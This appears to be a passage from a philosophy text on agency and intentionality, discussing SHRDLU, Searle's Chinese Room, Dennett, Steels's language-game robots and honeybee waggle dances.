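In *Intention*, Anscombe defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. In that sense, as O'Brien quotes her in *Actions and questions*, a positive answer gives a reason for acting. Someone who says they knocked a cup off the table because they were startled has answered "Why?" with a cause rather than a reason. The question does not apply in Anscombe's sense if the person can truthfully answer "I did not know I was doing that."

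In Anscombe's best-known example, a man moves his arm up and down to work a pump, works the pump to fill a house's water tank, and fills the tank to poison the people who live there. SHRDLU's answers in the conversation form the same kind of chain, explaining each action by a purpose such as cleaning off the red cube. The program could also reject a "why" question. When the person asked why it had dropped the biggest block, it found no record of dropping it and replied that it could not explain a non-existent event.

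Reading out a stack of goals may not count as answering, but SHRDLU at least does more than a lift that announces it is going down "because you pressed the button". The lift's engineer wrote that sentence in advance, whereas SHRDLU worked out that the green pyramid had to move before the red cube could. Its explanations are accurate because the goals it reports are the ones that directed the arm.

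Anscombe also held that the descriptions under which someone acts intentionally depend on what that person knows about what they are doing (Frey 2023). A man who knows that he is sawing a plank, but not that the plank is Smith's, intentionally saws the plank but does not intentionally saw Smith's plank. Similarly, SHRDLU could explain clearing the red cube but not, for example, blocking somebody's view of the box, because it recorded only the first.

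This knowledge does not come from watching oneself. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* recounts Anscombe's comparison between a shopping list and an inventory of the shopper's basket. If both lists say butter but the basket contains margarine, the shopper has made a mistake in following the shopping list, while the inventory is itself mistaken. SHRDLU's goals resemble the shopping list. The program did not infer what the arm was doing by watching it, and if a block had ended up in the wrong place, the arm would have failed to carry out the goal.

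The resemblance is in how the records work, but Anscombe was describing people who know what their words mean. A tape recorder could also play the words "to clean off the red cube". If SHRDLU's sentences mean nothing to it, it has only produced words that would be an answer if a person said them. Failing her test would not settle whether SHRDLU acted intentionally, though, since O'Brien argues that an action can be intentional without the question "Why?" applying to it.

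### The Chinese Room

The American philosopher John Searle argued that running a program can never by itself give a computer understanding. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, mainly discussed a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. Given a story in which a man gets a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying, it could answer that he did not eat the hamburger, although the story does not mention this. Searle added that the same argument would apply to SHRDLU. It goes as follows:

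1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, is in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing. People outside give him a second batch, together with rules in English for matching its characters to those in the first batch by shape alone.
2. They give him a third batch and more rules, which he uses to choose characters to hand back.
3. Unknown to him, these people call the first batch a "script" (it contains background information about such things as restaurants), the second a "story" and the third "questions". They call the rules "the program" and the characters he hands back "answers".
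4. With practice and better rules, his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's.
5. He still does not understand a word of Chinese. If the people outside give him stories in English, he answers equally well and does understand them.
6. A computer running the program has nothing that he lacks when he answers in Chinese. So running the program is not enough for understanding.

Searle says he understands some German, if less than English, while the computer's understanding "is zero". He later turned the argument into a short proof, which SIUE's *Searle* outlines. Programs are purely formal, meaning they deal with symbols only by their shapes. Minds have contents, meaning their states are about things. Form alone is not enough for content, so programs alone are not enough for minds.

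Searle did not work through the case of SHRDLU, but we can. In this version, the man in the room has SHRDLU's facts written in characters he cannot read, and its procedures written as English rules for handling those characters. When a command arrives, he follows the rules, piles up slips of paper that record the goals, and hands out other slips that move an arm he doesn't know about. Later he receives characters that mean "Why did you do that?" Following the rules, he finds a particular slip in the pile and copies out the one above it. He has given SHRDLU's answer without knowing that anybody asked a question or that anything moved. If SHRDLU has no more understanding than he does, it has not answered "Why?" in Anscombe's sense.

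According to the "systems reply", the man is only part of a system that also includes the rules and the slips, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. The computer scientist John McCarthy (1990), in *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article*, accepted this change to the story but still favoured the systems reply. He compared the man to a computer running an interpreter, a program that carries out another program.

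McCarthy's comparison suggests that we cannot simply infer what the system lacks from what the man lacks. A person could operate MENACE without knowing how to play noughts and crosses, as long as someone else announced who had won, and the matchboxes would learn just as well. But a gap in Searle's argument is not evidence that the system understands. Searle objects that the only reason to say it does is that it gives the right answers, and he disputes that right answers are enough.

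*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) examines the rulebook instead of the man. A Chinese speaker can multiply any two numbers, but a finite book cannot list every product, so a book that matches the speaker must contain a general method that correctly answers questions its writer never considered. Choi says that a system knows a subject if the number of independent answers it can give grows without limit while the length of its description stays fixed. SHRDLU plausibly knows something about blocks in this sense, since it used general procedures to build a steeple. Choi concludes that form is enough for meaning in any subject where we can specify which outputs are correct.

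But by this standard an ordinary multiplication program knows multiplication, and one of Searle's examples of something that understands nothing is an adding machine. Choi's argument shows that the rulebook cannot just be a giant table of answers, but not that the symbols mean anything to the system using them. Choi leaves the question of where that meaning comes from for another work.

### The robot reply and borrowed meaning

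Philosophers call this property intentionality, and it covers much more than intending to do something. A belief that it is raining has intentionality because it is about the rain. The word "eggs" on a shopping list also has it, but only because whoever wrote the list meant eggs. This is derived intentionality, which a thing gets from its makers or users, whereas original intentionality belongs to a thing in its own right. Searle thinks that people and many animals have the original kind, and that any intentionality computers seem to have is "solely in the minds" of the people who program and use them.

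For publication, Winograd replaced some of SHRDLU's symbols with more readable ones, such as RED and SUPPORT, but the program would have run the same way with either set. Winograd thought that a concept gets its meaning from its connections to all the other concepts in the model, and renaming the symbols would not change those connections. Searle would answer that the connections only lead to more symbols. The same network could describe crates on a dock that stacked the same way, and nothing inside the program would make it about blocks instead.

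According to the "robot reply", a computer would understand if it controlled a robot that could see through a television camera and move its limbs. SHRDLU's arm existed only on a screen, but we can imagine a version with a real arm and real blocks. Searle points out that anyone who gives this reply concedes that handling symbols is not enough. He then imagines the man from the Chinese Room inside the robot. Some of the Chinese characters that reach the man now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out work the motors. The man doesn't know this. He does not see the camera's images, and "he doesn't intend to move the robot's arm".

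This answer has the same weakness as his answer to the systems reply, because the man's lack of an intention doesn't show that the robot lacks one. It also ignores the connection between symbols and things that the robot reply added. If a symbol regularly appears when a red block is in front of the camera, that connection exists whether or not the man knows about it. It would not satisfy Dretske, though, because the symbol would control the arm as a result of Winograd's programming rather than the robot's learning. Stevan Harnad later gave the name "symbol grounding problem" to the question of how symbols could be connected to things without relying on a programmer's understanding. The problem comes up again with robots that learned words through language games.

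Searle admits that we would find it "irresistible" to credit a robot with intentionality if it behaved like a human being and we knew nothing else about it. He thinks we should stop once we learn that a formal program accounts for its behaviour. We have no such explanation for the behaviour of dogs and apes, and we can also see that they are made of similar stuff to ourselves. Searle allows that a machine made of other materials might think if it had the same causal powers as a brain, and he regards this as an empirical question. One of the commentaries printed with his article raises the question of how he would recognise a mind made of silicon without an abstract description of what it shared with ours. This is a fair objection, since "the same causal powers" doesn't specify which powers to look for.

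### Dennett's reply

Dennett denies that anything has original intentionality in Searle's sense. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987) he imagines a man who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to keep his hibernating body safe until then. The robot has to find energy, avoid dangers and make plans for situations the man could not foresee. Dennett argues that if the robot's states are about things only because of what its maker wanted, then our intentionality is derived too, because natural selection designed us as machines for preserving genes, much as the man designed the robot to preserve him. Searle could reply that natural selection doesn't want anything and so has no meanings to pass on, but he would still have to explain how brains came to have meanings of their own.

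On Dennett's view, if the intentional stance reliably predicts a system's behaviour, the system is a believer in the only sense there is.

The stance works well on SHRDLU within the blocks world. At the start of the published conversation, the person told it to pick up a big red block that had a green one on top. We would expect anyone who wanted the red block to move the green one first, and SHRDLU did so, although the command had not mentioned the green block. Later it needed a green cube for a stack and chose the one with nothing on it. We can predict this behavior without knowing anything about the parser or the planner.

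Treating a thermostat as a believer adds only absurd possibilities, such as that it doesn't feel like working because the weather is so nice. McCarthy had written that even machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle objected that telephones and adding machines would then have beliefs too, and a science of the mind could no longer distinguish minds from anything else. Dennett can avoid much of this objection by requiring that treating something as a believer reveal something a simpler description misses. But the difference between a thermostat and SHRDLU is then a matter of degree, and Dennett doesn't say exactly where belief begins.

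Searle thinks that real beliefs must have content that can be true or false, and that they can also be strong or weak, nervous or secure. SHRDLU meets part of this description, because it compared statements with its record of the table. When the person typed that there had been five blocks to the left of the box, it replied that there had been only four and listed them. But statements were either in the record or absent from it, so SHRDLU had nothing like a weak or nervous belief. It also accepted whatever the person typed about who owned the blocks, because Winograd had given it no other information about ownership.

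Outside the blocks world, the stance fails almost at once. Anyone who believes a message that the building is on fire will try to leave or at least ask where the fire is, but SHRDLU would presumably have stopped at the first word missing from its dictionary. It was limited even with simpler remarks. If a man looking for his toolbox says that he dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke, we understand that the table broke, because he wouldn't need tools for a broken bottle. If he is looking for the furniture polish, we assume that the bottle broke. Winograd wrote that his program made "only the most primitive use" of this kind of reasoning.

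A supporter of Dennett could reply that a cat's behaviour also makes sense only within a limited range, and that SHRDLU's narrowness shows only that it lacks general intelligence. That seems right, but it is also unclear what SHRDLU's beliefs would be about. A person who believes there is a red block on the table also expects the block to hurt if it lands on their foot. Winograd gave SHRDLU facts about such things as colour, shape, size and position, which he had selected as relevant to moving and discussing the blocks. We could predict its behaviour just as well by supposing that it had beliefs about stackable coloured shapes. So the stance gives some support for crediting SHRDLU with beliefs, but not with our beliefs about blocks. In 1978 Dennett, in a passage that Taylor & Francis quotes, praised Winograd for "ingenious and plausible partial solutions" to the problems facing any system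 that takes instructions, plans and keeps track of changes.

SHRDLU's internal workings give some support to the case that it is an agent because, unlike MENACE's boxes, they include a representation of a goal. An entry for clearing the red cube causes the arm to clear it. A realist about beliefs and desires looks for internal states of this sort. Searle and Dennett disagree about whether such states have any content of their own.

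### Understanding English and moving a block

Searle's thought experiment is mostly about understanding a language, which is not obviously necessary for agency. A cat, for example, can stalk birds without understanding Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that one could hold that an elaborate robot might have beliefs and desires like a dog's without understanding any natural language. It adds that the original argument does not directly support Searle's later move from understanding to intentionality and consciousness. If the Chinese Room shows only that SHRDLU does not understand English, SHRDLU might still have been an agent when it moved the blocks.

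Searle draws a wider conclusion. He says the robot has no intentional states at all and is "simply moving about as a result of its electrical wiring and its program." If he is right, then on the standard theory of action the robot does nothing intentionally, because it has no beliefs, desires or intentions to act on. But besides the man's failure to understand Chinese, this conclusion depends on a weak inference from the man's ignorance of the arm to the robot's not intending to move it. Even if Searle is right, his conclusion doesn't settle whether the robot has a simpler kind of agency, such as Burge's coordinated behaviour by a whole organism.

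A version of SHRDLU without English could have the same planner, a real arm and one permanent goal, to keep red blocks off the table. It would still clear obstacles and carry out plans of several steps. The original Chinese Room does not apply to this machine because it has no language to understand, though Searle could still put a man inside and say that the man has no idea what the symbols do. The machine would also plan ahead from a model of its environment, like the systems to which Butlin is willing to attribute reasons. But Winograd would have written the model, so the machine would still fail Butlin's learning requirement, and one could deny that it is an agent on that ground without relying on Searle.

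Even if SHRDLU understood English perfectly, its last answer, that it acted because the user asked it to, would raise another doubt. A removal man may also say that he moved a wardrobe because the customer asked him to, but if we ask why he does what customers ask, he can say that he wants to be paid. SHRDLU has no goal above the user's command, and so no reason of its own for obeying it. People's reasons also end eventually, but often at something they themselves simply want, such as not being in pain, whereas SHRDLU's end at what the user wanted.

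## Robots that learned words by playing language games

Winograd wrote the definitions that connected SHRDLU's words to one another, so any meaning they had came from him. In the late 1990s Luc Steels, a computer scientist working in Brussels and Paris, built robots that started with no words or concepts and had to develop both by communicating about what their cameras picked up. The robots did little else, so they are a good test of how much learning and communicating add to the case for agency.

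### The guessing game

*The Talking Heads experiment* (Steels, 2015) describes the largest of these projects. Each site had two cameras on motorised mounts, about a metre apart, facing a white board with coloured shapes. The participants were programs that travelled between sites over the internet and took control of a camera when their turn came. Steels calls these programs "agents" in the loose sense used in computer science, but "players" is more neutral.

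A round of the game goes like this:

1. The system picks two players at random and makes one the speaker and the other the hearer.
2. The speaker's camera moves about at random until it finds an area with at least two clear shapes. The hearer's camera turns to the same area.
3. The speaker chooses one shape, the topic, and looks for a feature that the topic has and the other shapes lack.
4. It utters the word that it links most strongly with that feature. If it has no word for the feature, it can make one up from random syllables.
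5. The hearer looks up the feature that it links with the word, finds the shape with that feature, and points to it by aiming its camera.
6. If this shape is the topic, the round succeeds. If it isn't, or if the hearer doesn't know the word, the speaker points to the topic. The hearer then looks for a feature that sets this shape apart and links the word with it.

The players have to develop the features too. The cameras supply measurements such as a shape's horizontal position, vertical position and brightness, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A player can cut a scale in half, and can cut either half again for finer distinctions. Cutting the horizontal scale in half, for example, lets it distinguish left (below 0.5) from right. It makes these cuts more or less at random and drops the ones that rarely help. Names such as "left" are Steels's, and the players do not use them.

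Neither player has access to the other's features. When the speaker points, the hearer learns which shape the speaker meant, but not which feature the word describes. Steels compares this to a problem described by the philosopher W. V. Quine. An anthropologist who hears a native speaker say "gavagai" as a white rabbit runs past cannot tell whether the word means the animal, its colour or its running.

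### How a word catches on

Each player keeps a score $s$ between 0 and 1 for every link between a word and a feature. After a successful round, both players raise the score of the link they used and lower the scores of its competitors. After a failure, they lower the score of the link they used and leave the rest alone:

$$s \to \min(s+0.1,\ 1)\quad\text{for a link used in a success,}$$

$$s \to \max(s-0.1,\ 0)\quad\text{for its competitors, or for a link used in a failure.}$$

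For the speaker, the competitors are other words for the same feature. For the hearer, they are other features linked with the same word.

Steels illustrates this with the made-up word "lu". The table below adapts his example to show the scores, assuming that a new link starts at 0 and the same player speaks each time.

| Round | What happens | Speaker: "lu" = low | Hearer: "lu" = left | Hearer: "lu" = low |
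|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are two shapes, and the topic is both lower and further left than the other. The speaker makes up "lu" for "low". The hearer doesn't know the word, and after the speaker points, it guesses "left". | 0 | 0 | no link |
| 2 | The same two shapes are on view. The hearer takes "lu" to mean "left" and points to the right shape. | 0.1 | 0.1 | no link |
| 3 | There are now four shapes, and more than one is on the left. The hearer cannot pick one out, so the round fails. The speaker points, and the hearer adds "low" as a second meaning. | 0 | 0 | 0 |
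| 4 | The same four shapes are on view. Only "low" picks out a single shape, so the hearer uses that meaning and succeeds. | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The second round succeeds although the players link "lu" with different features. If low shapes were always on the left, the players would never notice the difference. Steels thinks this often happens between people too. A colour-blind driver may recognise a red light by its place at the top and still be able to communicate with others about traffic lights.

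In a larger group, several words for the same feature usually arise at the same time. In one simulation with ten players, "notabefe" and "faluleru" came into use for dark shapes. "Faluleru" happened to come up slightly more often, so its score rose, and players who knew both words then used it more. After 2,000 rounds, it had replaced the competing words in the common vocabulary. Features also have scores, based on how often using them has led to success, so the players' concepts become more alike as their words do.

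### Two thousand players

Steels opened the experiment to the public at an exhibition in Antwerp in June 1999, with other sites in Brussels and Paris. Over the summer the players completed 400,000 rounds, and the number of players grew to just under 2,000. Over roughly the first 200,000 rounds, the success rate was generally between 70 and 80 per cent. A hearer that pointed at random would be right half the time with two shapes on view and a quarter of the time with four.

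The players accumulated about 8,000 words and 500 concepts, but many of the words were short-lived. The core vocabulary had about 100 words, and eight of them accounted for around 80 per cent of use. Four of these stood for positions: "gorewa" (top), "down" (bottom), "wogglesplat" (left) and "sesubipu" (right). The other four stood for red, green, blue and light.

Members of the public supplied some of this vocabulary, because they could create their own players and teach them words. A few days into the experiment, "green" had somehow come to mean red. Steels began teaching his own players "rouge" instead, and it became the common word for red. He considers the experiment a success, but regrets that the effort of keeping it running prevented better data collection and analysis.

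Steels wanted the public to have the final say on whether anything cognitive was going on, as long as anyone could inspect the machinery. Many users grew attached to their players and were upset when they could not get to the sites. These reactions are weak evidence of agency, because people readily see agency even in moving geometric shapes.

### Learning a person's words

A robot that talks to people needs their words rather than its own. In *AIBO's first words*, Steels and Kaplan adapted the language game so that a person could teach a robot, Sony's dog-like AIBO. According to BBC News, the team taught it the names of three kinds of object: a red ball, a yellow puppet called Smiley and a small imitation AIBO called Poo-chi. Their AIBO had a state-of-the-art speech system and twice the computing capacity of the model in the shops.

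Steels told the BBC that showing the robot an object and saying "ball" was not enough. The teacher also had to encourage and correct it, and set up situations in which it could learn, because the same ball produces a different image from each side and in each light, and the images alone don't show which of them belong together. A teacher who says "ball" each time supplies that information. Steels writes more generally in *The role of language in learning grounded representations* that language gives a learner feedback and narrows the concepts it might form. Steels and Kaplan reported that this kind of teaching got communication started. They argued that words must therefore help form a learner's categories, not just label categories it already has.

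The AIBO experiment is closer to the vacuum cleaner that accepts spoken requests than the Talking Heads experiment is, because the robot learned words from a person and a person could tell whether it had them right. But there were only three kinds of object, so the robot could succeed by telling those three apart, even if it couldn't distinguish a ball from a tomato.

### Names for places

A Talking Head's words apply to what is in front of the camera. The Lingodroids, a pair of mobile robots at the University of Queensland, developed words for places. *The formation, generative power, and evolution of toponyms* (Schulz, Prasser and colleagues) explains that this is harder because a robot cannot directly perceive a place, since the concept depends on how locations are related in space. Each robot therefore built its own map. *Lingodroids* (Schulz, Wyeth and Wiles, 2011) describes how such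 robots can come to share names for places although neither has access to the other's map.

The robots began with a "where are we" game. If they were in an area without a name, one of them made up a word from random syllables and sent it to the other (University of Queensland, 2011). They communicated in tones like those of a telephone keypad, which carry well in a noisy office. BBC News' *Robots develop language to 'talk' to each other* gives "kuzo", "jaro" and "fexo" as examples of the names, which each typically covered an area a couple of metres across.

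In further games, the robots developed words for distances and directions. For example, "vupe hiza" meant a medium-long distance to the east. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Lingodroid robots invent their own spoken language*, after several hundred games the robots agreed on directions to within 10 degrees and on distances to within 0.375 metres. They could also use the language to map areas they had been unable to explore.

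This last result shows that a robot can have a word for a place it has never encountered, because it can combine a known place with a distance and a direction to get a new one. The robots also used the words to decide where to go. In one game they tried to meet at a distant location, so one robot's word affected where the other drove, whereas a Talking Head that hears a word only turns its camera.

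### Did these robots solve the symbol grounding problem?

We saw that Winograd's network of concepts could just as well have described crates on a dock. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad set out the general difficulty, which is how the interpretation of a system's symbols could belong to the system itself, instead of being "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He compares the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where each definition leads to more symbols that the learner cannot read.

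Steels (2008) claims in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?* that experiments like his have solved this problem. He calls a symbol grounded if the system has a method for deciding, from what it senses, whether the symbol's concept applies to a thing. By that definition, some robots had grounded symbols as early as the 1970s. Shakey, a robot built in California, could obey a command to go into the next room and approach a big pyramid. But its designers had worked out what would count as "big" and as a "pyramid" and programmed it in, so Steels accepts that the meanings came from them. He therefore also requires the robot to establish the connections between symbols and things itself.

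Steels also rules out robots that learn from labelled examples, since people still choose the examples and supply the words and concepts. This seems to rule out the AIBO experiment too, because its words and categories came from a human teacher. The Talking Heads and Lingodroids are better candidates.

In Steels's main example from 2008, robots play a game about colours, starting with no colour categories. If a robot cannot tell the colour of the object being talked about from the others on the table, it stores a new typical colour and later adjusts the boundaries around it. Twenty players came close to complete success. When players only practised telling colours apart, without naming them, their categories varied much more from player to player. Steels concludes that the players develop their own meanings, connect them to the world through their own sensors, and agree on words for them.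 He judges this by their success in the game, since players that failed at any of these steps would do no better than chance.

Researchers disagree about how much has been settled. Cangelosi, in *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem*, thinks the most research is needed on how to move from linking words with things to relating symbols to one another. "Wogglesplat" applies to shapes on the left, but the human word "left" also belongs to a system in which it contrasts with "right" and combines with "of the table". The Lingodroids' combinations of distance and direction are a small step towards such a system. Steels says that there is still a lot to learn, and that his team has gone on to study grammar and differences in point of view. He also limits his claim to words that can be grounded through the senses, which excludes "serendipity" and "holy water".

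A narrow solution would be enough for agency, because a creature with only a few concepts of its own could still act on them. Two other objections would undermine even the narrow claim if they succeed.

### What the designers supplied

Steels and his colleagues supplied the rules of the game, the measurements, the syllables, the means of pointing and the rule for changing scores. A fault in the first week of the exhibition suggests how much the players' success depended on this design. The players were doing badly, and Steels and his colleague Frédéric Kaplan found that the hearers' procedure for identifying the shape a speaker pointed to was not working at all. After the two men fixed this and two other faults, players in Paris quickly built up a successful vocabulary. Steels and Kaplan had also improved the lighting and put up simpler arrangements of shapes, so we cannot tell how much of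 the improvement came from fixing the hearers' procedure.

When a colleague asked about learned and innate abilities, Steels replied that the basic machinery is innate, such as a memory that links words and meanings in both directions. This is a good answer for the words and features. A child doesn't design its own memory either, and we don't say that its parents' genes supplied the meaning of every word it learns. Nobody told the players to develop a word for "left" or to choose "wogglesplat", and other players in front of other boards would have developed different words and perhaps different features.

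The answer works less well for the goal. Steels acknowledges that the game assumes players that want to communicate and cooperate, but replies that one could embed it in a larger setting where communication is vital for survival. He cites simulations in which cooperation and communication evolved. That may well be possible, but it would be a different experiment. The Talking Heads raise a score after a success because their program requires it, and the score affects only which words and features they use in later rounds.

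### Is a reliable link a meaning?

A smoke alarm responds reliably to smoke, but few people would say its beep means anything to the alarm. One could similarly describe the link between "wogglesplat" and shapes on the left as a stored number that makes one event more likely to follow another. Searle's man inside the robot could update such numbers without knowing they had anything to do with shapes.

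Searle thinks that intentionality depends on the brain's biochemistry, as lactation depends on the body's. Steels replies that we should explain it by how a system is organised, as we explain money by conventions, laws and banks rather than by what coins are made of. People carried on paying for things when the euro replaced the franc and the lira. If Steels is right, a robot made of silicon could still mean what it says, but the Talking Heads may not have the right organisation. His test is whether they succeed in the game, and Searle denies that getting the right answers is enough.

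Dretske's theory gives a better reply because it distinguishes the Talking Heads from the smoke alarm. An engineer connected the alarm's sensor to its beeper, whereas a player learns to say "lu" when it classifies a shape as low. The link between the classification and the word grows stronger partly because the shapes classified this way really are low. If they weren't, hearers would point to the wrong shapes and the link's score would fall. On Dretske's view, the player's internal state therefore represents the shape as low, and saying "lu" is an action that this representation causes. Anyone who rejects his view has to say what more a very simple belief would need. The fourth round above shows that a player can replace a link that causes trouble, which a smoke alarm cannot do.

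These robots have a better claim to beliefs than SHRDLU or MENACE. SHRDLU had a detailed record of its blocks, but Winograd supplied the connection between that record and anything outside it. MENACE learned, but a person had to look at the board and find the right box. A Talking Head classifies the shapes itself, using distinctions that it developed and kept because they proved useful. If SHRDLU was a weak candidate for agency partly because its symbols were not about anything, grounding largely removes that weakness.

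### A word for the triangle, but no use for it

On the standard theory of action, though, an agent must have desires as well as beliefs. Steels compares the guessing game to asking a friend at dinner for the salt. If she passes the salmon, you point and say "no, the salt", much as a speaker points when a round fails. But you ask for the salt because you want it on your food. When a Talking Head gets a hearer to pick out the triangle, the round ends, and the Talking Head has no use for the triangle. Its only candidate for a desire is the rule that rewards success, and nothing in the player represents success as something to bring about.

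Butlin's account of agency doesn't require beliefs and desires, but the Talking Heads seem to fit it less well than MENACE does. A speaker in the guessing game chooses a word, finds out whether it worked, and changes the score. Unlike a move in noughts and crosses, the word has no effect on the next scene, so the speaker is more like a single matchbox with a bandit problem than the whole of MENACE. A speaker's words do influence what other players say later, and so its own future success, but each change in a score depends only on whether the current round succeeded.

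The Lingodroids' meeting game is closer to ordinary action, since a robot has to get to the place that the word names. But its only evident reason for meeting the other robot is that the researchers set it the task.

Steels's own account of meaning makes this gap more serious. In 2008 he wrote that something is meaningful if it is important in some way, for example for survival, keeping a job or social relations. The colour of a mushroom is meaningful to someone who has to tell poisonous mushrooms from the others. He concluded that meaning requires at least a task, and an agent whose interaction with its environment works towards achieving it. The guessing game provides a task, but whether a shape is on the left can matter to a Talking Head only because it affects the robot's scores. If something must be important to the robot itself to be meaningful, the robot's lack of a purpose of its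 own weakens both the claim that its words have meaning and the claim that it acts.

One could reply that this sets the standard too high. Someone might learn the names of fifty birds only for a quiz, and the names would still mean something to them. But that person presumably wants to win the quiz, or at least enjoy it.

Before the Talking Heads, Steels and his students built small wheeled robots that ran on batteries and had to recharge at a station. Lights inside black cylinders drew on the same energy supply, and the robots had to dim them by pushing against the cylinders, or too little energy would be left for charging. Steels reports that the robots learned to recharge and to coordinate their efforts, though critics saw little more than the intelligence of a rat. The robots had no words, but if they had developed one for "the charger is free", using it correctly would have helped them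 keep running, which no word did for the Talking Heads.

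## Honeybees: learning and signalling without general intelligence

A honeybee that finds a good patch of flowers can dance to show its nestmates where to find it, and the colony lives on what they bring home. The Talking Heads had no comparable use for their words. Bees also learn, though few people would say they have general intelligence. Still, philosophers who do not tie agency to reasoning usually accept that a bee is an agent. If they are right, a lack of general intelligence cannot stop a robot from being one, and anyone who thinks the robot isn't an agent has to name something else that the bee has and the robot lacks.

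The honeybee is an imperfect comparison for the robot. A worker bee also cleans cells, feeds larvae, builds comb and defends the nest, so its abilities are much broader than those of a robot vacuum cleaner. At most, the bee shows that agency does not require anything like human generality.

### How the dance indicates a place

A returning forager dances on the comb. It walks straight ahead while shaking its abdomen, then circles back to where it started and repeats, usually alternating between left and right. The straight part, called the waggle run, carries the information about direction and distance. *Neuroethology of the Waggle Dance* points out that the hive is dark, so followers have to pick up the dance without seeing it.

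The angle of the waggle run gives the direction. A bee dancing on a level surface in the open simply points its run at the goal. *Honey bees communicate distance via non-linear waggle duration functions* explains that on the vertical comb, straight up stands for the direction of the sun. So

$$\text{bearing of the food} = \text{bearing of the sun} + \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the angle of the run, measured clockwise from straight up.

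Suppose the sun is due south, at 180°, and a bee dances 45° to the left of vertical. Then $\alpha$ is −45°, and the food lies at 135°, to the south-east. If the sun has moved to 200° by the time the bee dances again, it must dance 65° to the left of vertical to indicate the same flowers.

The duration of the run gives the distance. *Path integration and optic flow in flying insects* reports that the relationship is roughly linear for flights from under 100 metres to over a kilometre, and that the rate varies between environments. At an illustrative rate of one second per kilometre, a half-second run would send followers 500 metres to the south-east.

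The flowers are out of sight of the hive, so the dance indicates something neither bee can sense at the time. *The cognitive side of communication in social insects* calls the dance the only known symbolic communication in an invertebrate.

### Do bees learn to dance?

Karl von Frisch, the biologist who decoded the waggle dance, thought that instinct governed most of what bees do and that their brains were "not made for thinking". Biologists long took the dance to be entirely innate. A team in China and California tested this by raising bees that had nobody to copy, and published the results in *Science* in 2023. *A Method for Studying Social Signal Learning of the Waggle Dance* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes how they did it.

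The researchers set up five experimental colonies, each with a queen and 2,800 workers that were all one day old. Five control colonies had 2,600 workers of all ages and 200 one-day-olds. When the young bees began to forage, the researchers trained them to visit a feeder of sugar solution 150 metres away and filmed the first dances of five bees from each colony. The dancers from the experimental colonies were about nine days old and had never followed a dance, while those from the control colonies were about ten days old and had been able to follow experienced dancers. The researchers measured errors in direction as the largest difference between the angles of six successive waggle runs.

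The bees without experienced dancers to follow varied more than the control bees in the direction of their waggle runs, more often failed to alternate left and right turns, and signalled too great a distance. Twenty days later, their dances were more orderly and their directional errors were smaller, but they still overstated the distance. The control bees' directional errors were as small in their first dances as those of older, experienced bees.

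Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the later improvement could have come from following other dancers, practice, age or a combination of these. The experimental colonies also lacked all older bees, not only dancers, and their absence might have affected the young bees in some other way. Learning from other dancers is still the natural explanation for the difference in first dances. Tan Ken, one of the researchers, suggested to the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2023) that this learning might help bees adjust to the shape of their own colony's dance floor.

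But the bees without models still danced recognisably, so learning seems to refine a link between flight and dance that is mostly inborn. On Dretske's theory, which makes learning essential to action, the dance is therefore a weaker case of action than the flight to the feeder. A bee has to learn where the feeder is, but not that a longer flight calls for a longer waggle run. The dance also seems a weaker case on Butlin's account, because sugar rewards a bee for flying to the right place, whereas it is unclear what reward, if any, a dancer gets for directing others accurately.

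### A mechanical dancer

Axel Michelsen and colleagues built a mechanical bee that danced in the hive and recruited real bees. Nobody considered the model an agent. It had not found any food, and the people running it decided what its dance would indicate.

So we can't tell from the followers' response whether the dancer is acting. A signal can affect its audience even if its producer has no idea what it is for, whether that producer is a machine that dances for bees or one that talks to people. The difference between the model and a real dancer must lie in what happens before the dance. A real bee has flown to the flowers, and its dance varies with where it has been.

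Engineers could in principle close much of this gap with a robot that flew out, found sugar and danced to indicate where it was. Some evidence suggests that they would have to reproduce more than von Frisch supposed. Bees judge distance partly by optic flow, the movement of the surroundings across their eyes as they fly. *Landmark knowledge overrides optic flow in honeybee waggle dance distance estimation* describes an experiment in which researchers moved a hive overnight to an unfamiliar area and fed the bees at the end of a six-metre tunnel. The marked bees performed 298 waggle dances, which normally indicate food over 100 metres away, and only two of the round dances that bees use for food close by. The researchers ran further experiments with a colony that had already spent three weeks in the area, and the paper concludes that knowledge of landmarks can override optic flow. If so, the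 distance a bee signals can depend on what it has learned about the area as well as on a built-in measure of distance.

Bees can also follow dances in a foreign dialect. *East Learns from West* reports that Asiatic honeybees in a mixed colony understood the dances of European ones, although their own dances use longer waggle runs. The Asiatic bees may have learned this, but the study did not test whether they had.

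The waggle dance also varies with its audience, though this probably takes less intelligence than it seems to. Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The audience shapes the information content of the honey bee waggle dance*, found that dancers became less precise when followers were scarce, even if the dance floor was crowded with bees too young to follow. They attribute this to dancers with few followers moving around more in search of them, which makes the next run less accurate. They suggest that dancers probably detect followers by simple cues such as touch.

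None of this amounts to general intelligence, and it may not amount to a mind. Aguilera argues in a doctoral thesis that the behaviour of some animals, such as insects, calls for a computational explanation but does not justify attributing minds to them. On the standard theory of action, a bee without beliefs and desires would do nothing intentionally. Calling it an agent would therefore require an account of agency that does not depend on beliefs and desires.

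### Burge: behaviour by the whole organism

Tyler Burge's 2009 account of primitive agency is of this kind. Burge counts as action "functioning, coordinated behavior by the whole organism" that comes from the organism's central capacities and not purely from a subsystem. Wong explains that Burge starts from the contrast between central and peripheral control in animals with nervous systems and applies something like it to single cells.

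A bee flying to a feeder easily qualifies as an agent on this account, since it coordinates its wings with what it sees and remembers. When a bee stings a mammal, the sting usually tears loose and keeps pumping venom by itself, but the sting does not qualify because this is the activity of a part, like the movements of a severed octopus arm. The account therefore gives a sensible result in a case that was a problem for Floridi and Sanders, and we can apply it without first deciding whether bees have beliefs.

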